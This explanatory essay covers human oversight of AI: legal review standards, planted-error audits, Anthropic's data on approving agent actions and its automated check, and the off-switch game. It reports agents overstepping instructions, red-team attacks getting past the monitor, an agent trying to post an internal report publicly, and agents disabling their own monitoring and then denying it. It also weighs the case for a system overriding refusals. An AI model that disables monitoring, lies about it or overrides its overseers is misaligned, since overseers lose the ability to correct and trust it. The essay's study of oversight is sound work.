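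Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used for recruitment and credit scoring, so that overseers can override and stop them, understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

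These duties are law, but most companies don't have to comply yet. The Act originally set an August 2026 deadline for most high-risk systems. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, gives December 2027 as the current deadline for most global companies. The European Commission's proposal for the delay gave AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. McClune complains that nobody has specified how to carry out or enforce the oversight.

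In a September 2026 report quoted by Crick, the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. It wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, chief scientific adviser at a British government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that they also need permission and time to act on that view. The committee recommends that the government introduce an AI Bill and create a new regulator, but these proposals are not yet law.

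### What would prove that a review is real?

| Source of the standard | What would count as evidence of real review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with the guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling | A competent reviewer with power to change the decision considers all relevant data, and the score doesn't settle nearly every case | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A person has meaningful involvement in each decision; if not, people can obtain human intervention and contest the result | In force since February 2026 |
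| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's design lets overseers understand, override and stop it | Law, but most high-risk systems have until December 2027 |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | The reviewer is informed and independent enough to form their own view | Recommendation |

An organisation could meet most of these standards with job descriptions, training records and screenshots of an override button. These can prove that a reviewer had the power to intervene, but not that the reviewer would notice an error. Independence is also hard to document. Recording their own answer before seeing the system's didn't help participants in the heart-sound trial, though such a record would seem like good evidence of independence.

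The SCHUFA ruling comes closest to looking at behaviour, because under it, how often lenders follow the score matters. But a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether people are reviewing carefully. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that users of RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia, agree with it 96.8% of the time. Only 18% of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend are correct, so the reviewers may well be letting many errors through. Yet if most prisoners get a low-risk rating and most of those ratings are right, even a careful reviewer would agree with the tool in the great majority of cases.

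Treating high agreement as proof of rubber-stamping would also create a bad incentive. Suppose a lender's model is right 98% of the time and the lender's staff agree with it 98% of the time. If the lender is worried about Article 22, it could ask staff to overrule the model more often to look independent, and most of the added overrides would reverse correct recommendations.

Planted errors would provide better evidence. If a lender slips 50 wrong recommendations into a reviewer's ordinary work and the reviewer catches 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. A reviewer who catches only three is clearly not checking much, even if they override many of the other recommendations. The lender would also have to count how many correct recommendations the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer could otherwise score well by rejecting too many. To check that the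 reviewer has real authority, the lender could record how often managers reverse the reviewer's overrides, and whether reviewers who disagree with the system fall behind on targets that can be met only by approving nearly everything.

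## Does human approval still protect when AI agents act on their own?

A loan officer or a judge usually makes one decision per case. An AI agent takes many steps to complete a task, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. It may ask a person's permission before any step that could do damage. Each request is a recommendation, and refusing it is an override. A person who supervises agents may get hundreds of these requests a day.

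### Longer tasks and shared mistakes

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

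METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the horizon measures task difficulty, not the time an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A supervisor who repeated a 27-hour task before approving the result would therefore spend more than three working days on a task the agent may have finished in one day.

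Checking work is often much quicker than repeating it. If a program is supposed to sort a list, running it shows whether it does. But METR, which deliberately chooses tasks that a computer can score, found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. A supervisor who checks only whether the tests pass will miss some of the faults that lowered those scores.

Agents can also make the same mistake many times at once. Suppose 1,000 employees each have an independent 1% chance per day of misreading an instruction. The company will see about 10 mistakes a day and rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model all misread the same kind of instruction, which comes up on one day in a hundred. The average is still 10 a day, but the company sees none for months and then 1,000 in one day. Real copies work on different tasks, so their errors won't overlap this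 completely. Shared errors are also easier to fix, because correcting the model once corrects every copy. But a reviewer who has seen months of good work has little reason to expect the bad day, and a second copy of the model checking the work may miss the error too.

### How often people refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97% of its permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. When the agent asked users to approve a plan instead of a single action, they rejected 39%. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

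An approval rate of 97% could be right if nearly all the requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran a planted-error test. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a separate AI model that reviews an agent's actions, and it blocked 89%. The published counts imply this breakdown:

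| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

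The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If they refused harmless commands 3% of the time, as users do with requests in general, their $d'$ was about 0.8 overall and 0.2 after 50 requests, which is close to guessing.

These testers had less to lose than most users, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its customers could do without interruptions. But the commands were obviously dangerous, so people probably wouldn't do much better with subtle ones.

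Data from real use also favor the automated check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm, and the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

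The automated check also has weaknesses. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not want it to delete the shared copy. Anyone who finds such a gap can exploit it against every user. Apollo Research, a safety company that Anthropic brought in to attack the check, got 12% of its attacks past the check at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

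Many users had already stopped reviewing each action. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, about half the users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests turned off.

Some of these users may now watch the agent instead of approving its actions in advance. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. According to Blockchain News, the share exceeded 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Those users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This could be a sensible way to divide their attention, since someone who has seen an agent fail many times should know when to step in. But people who stay for 750 sessions may differ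 from those who give up early, and an interruption helps only if it comes before the damage.

### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the agent will accept a refusal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a system that aims to do what is best for a person would have a reason to let that person stop it. The system moves first and has three choices:

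1. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. The person then gets the action's value, $U$, which may be positive or negative.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The person either allows it, which is worth $U$, or switches the system off, which is worth 0.

The system doesn't know $U$ exactly. Suppose it estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is then worth $9 - 4 = 5$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting can be worth more or less than 5, depending on the reviewer:

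| Reviewer | Good actions allowed | Bad actions blocked | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 9.0 |
| Fairly good | 90% | 60% | 6.5 |
| Too suspicious | 70% | 60% | 4.7 |

The fairly good reviewer keeps 8.1 of the 9 points from good actions and lets through 1.6 points of harm. The suspicious reviewer lets through the same harm but keeps only 6.3 points, which is worse than having no review. By the break-even rule, a reviewer who blocks 60% of these bad actions has to refuse fewer than about 27% of the good ones to do better than no review.

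The system's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and its next best choice:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the reviewer allows an action worth $U$. With a perfect reviewer, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the system thinks the action could be either good or bad. The proof rests on what a refusal reveals. A perfect reviewer refuses only harmful actions, so a system that aims to benefit the person loses nothing by being refused. If lightning were as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, waiting for it would be pointless.

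With an imperfect reviewer, the answer depends on how uncertain the system is. If its estimate of $U$ follows a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and $P(C)$ is the chance that the reviewer overturns the system's best guess. The second term is what the system would expect to lose if those reversals were random. The first is what it gains because they aren't. As the system becomes more certain, $\sigma^2$ shrinks and so does the first term, but a reviewer who makes mistakes will still overturn some good decisions.

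A system that is sure its action is worth +10 would therefore expect to lose 1 point by consulting even the fairly good reviewer, who blocks one good action in ten. Bypassing the reviewer does no harm if the system is right, but if it is overconfident, the reviewer cannot correct it in exactly the cases where correction matters. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person sends the system a signal about their preferences. When the person's rationality is limited, the system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

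Developers can't solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a system that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. The game also describes an idealised system that calculates expected value. Today's agents don't necessarily work like that, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular agent will accept a refusal.

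The game is still useful for judging reviewers. If a reviewer allows 97% of the good actions in the example and blocks 13.6% of the bad ones, like Anthropic's testers, waiting for their decision is worth about 5.3, slightly more than acting at once. At the 5% catch rate after 50 requests, waiting is worth about 4.9, slightly less than acting at once.

In practice, far fewer than one request in ten is dangerous. If only one in 1,000 is, and the reviewer blocks 13.6% of those and refuses 3% of the rest, a missed danger has to be about 220 times as bad as a needless refusal for the review to be worthwhile. Losing a company's customer records could easily be that bad, since a needless refusal may only make the agent try another route. So even this poor review could be worth having for some actions, if nothing better were available and it took little of the reviewer's time.

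### Should a system ever ignore a refusal?

The suspicious reviewer also raises the question of whether a system should always obey. This reviewer refuses 33 of 100 proposals, 27 of them good and 6 bad. Carrying out all 33 anyway would gain 270 points and lose 240, so an obedient system gives up a net gain of 30 points, or 0.3 for each of the 100 proposals. The fairly good reviewer refuses 9 good proposals and 6 bad ones, and ignoring those 15 refusals would lose a net 150 points.

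Smitha Milli and colleagues argue in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, so a system that works out what they really want can do better for them than one that follows every order literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to stop on a busy road because the child had pressed a big red button.

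The reply is that ignoring the reviewer helps only if the system is right about what people want. Suppose that 30 of the 100 proposals are bad, but the system still estimates only 10. The suspicious reviewer now refuses 21 good proposals and 18 bad ones. Carrying these out gains 210 points and loses 720, a net loss of 5.1 points per proposal across all 100. Ignoring the reviewer gains 0.3 points per proposal if the system's estimate is right and loses 5.1 if it is wrong in this way, so obeying is better on average if the chance of that error is above about 6%.

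A system could in principle do this calculation itself and obey when in doubt. Ryan Carey explains in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) why that may not be enough. In the systems he considers, the designers specify a range of things people might value, and the system infers from people's behaviour which ones they do value. If the designers leave out something people value, the system can't learn it. For example, suppose an agent's model assumes that people may care about speed and cost but not privacy. When a supervisor refuses to let it upload customer records to a cheap public server, nothing in the model accounts for the refusal. The agent may then conclude that the supervisor makes a lot of mistakes, and give the next refusal less weight.

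Carey argues that a system's obedience to a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, such as one small component that engineers have verified, rather than on the system's whole model of human values being right. This is hard to achieve. Soares and colleagues (2015) tried to design goals that would make a system accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a system indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

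Milli and colleagues also studied systems with mistaken models of people, found that these systems performed worse, and concluded that systems should err on the side of obedience. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who decides when a system may disobey. The toddler example is a poor argument for letting the system decide, because the car's owner can settle in advance who may stop the car. An organisation can likewise remove a bad reviewer's authority, so that an agent doesn't have to judge each refusal.

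Obeying a mistaken refusal also does less harm when the agent can propose the action again with a better explanation. The refusal then only causes a delay, whereas an action taken by mistake may be permanent.

### When the agent supplies the evidence

The reviewer in the off-switch game can tell, at least roughly, whether an action is good, but an agent's supervisor often has only the agent's own account of the action. Anthropic describes a case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer system, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the agent had asked for permission to cancel "your job", the user would probably have agreed, even though the job might have belonged to someone else.

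When the agent's account is equally reassuring for good and bad actions, a reviewer who relies on it will approve both equally often, however carefully they read. In the earlier example, someone who approves 90% of both delays the work and lowers the average value from 5 to 4.5. This can happen even when the agent isn't deceptive, because an agent that has mistaken one job for another will describe the wrong job as confidently as the right one.

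A good explanation can still help a reviewer who has something to compare it with, as it did for the loan evaluators who noticed when an algorithm's reasons contradicted its decision. Without that comparison, it may do harm. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check so that the agent can't use them to get a bad action approved. The check was worse at catching agents that had overstepped when it was given those explanations and the output of the agent's tools. But without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the check can't tell whether the agent found that job in a search or made it up.

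A person supervising an agent needs evidence that the agent didn't write. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County coped with a faulty score partly because they had heard the phone call and could look up the family's records. For an agent's supervisor, the equivalents are the changed files themselves, the results of tests that someone else wrote, and a log that the agent can't edit. Agents may interfere with such safeguards even without an attacker's help. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October 2026 disclosure by OpenAI that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one then denied having done so. A company that wants its supervisors to have independent evidence therefore has to make sure the agent can't control the monitoring.

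### Stopping, redirecting and undoing

Like the sanity check in investing, an off switch can prevent a bad action but can't supply a better one. Redirecting an agent can achieve more. If the perfect reviewer in the example could replace each bad action with a safer one worth 6, the average value would rise from 9 to 9.6. But the reviewer would then have to know what the agent should do instead, and the agent will carry out a correction even if it is wrong.

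Redirection is easiest before the work begins, when a person can read a plan and change it without losing any work. Users' much higher rejection rate for plans suggests that many already intervene at this point. Later, the agent can do some of the redirecting itself by looking for a safer way to do the task when Anthropic's automated check blocks an action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. The user then only has to deal with cases the agent couldn't resolve, but the agent also gets several attempts to get a similar action past the check.

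Stopping an agent can also do harm. The off-switch game counts stopping as 0, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave the data split between two systems. If every refusal in the example loses 15 points, the perfect reviewer still averages 7.5, compared with 5 for no review. The fairly good reviewer's average falls from 6.5 to about 4.3, which is worse than no review. An agent can reduce this harm by working in stages and asking for approval at points where stopping leaves everything intact.

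Approval in advance matters less when someone can undo the action. Suppose people notice 80% of the bad actions afterwards and reverse them, which cuts the harm from each of those actions from 40 points to 5. Letting the agent act without approval is then worth 7.8 points on average, compared with 6.5 with the fairly good reviewer. People in this case only have to notice which actions went wrong, rather than predict which ones will.

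Anthropic grades harm on a scale that partly reflects this. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own computer scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Its check never approves sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though people in a test caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice would make sense if reviewers pay much more attention to a few important requests than to a long series of trivial ones, but the evidence for this is limited. Even early in their sessions, the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, so fewer requests alone are unlikely to be enough. For irreversible actions, a company could require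 both the automated check and approval from a named person who has looked at the affected files, and could plant errors to test whether that person really looks.

Some actions also become harder to undo with time. An engineer can restore a deleted file until the backup expires, and can reverse a faulty change more easily before other people build on it. Publishing something leaves almost no time to undo it. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. If the agent had posted the report, deleting it a minute later would not have removed any copies that strangers had already made.
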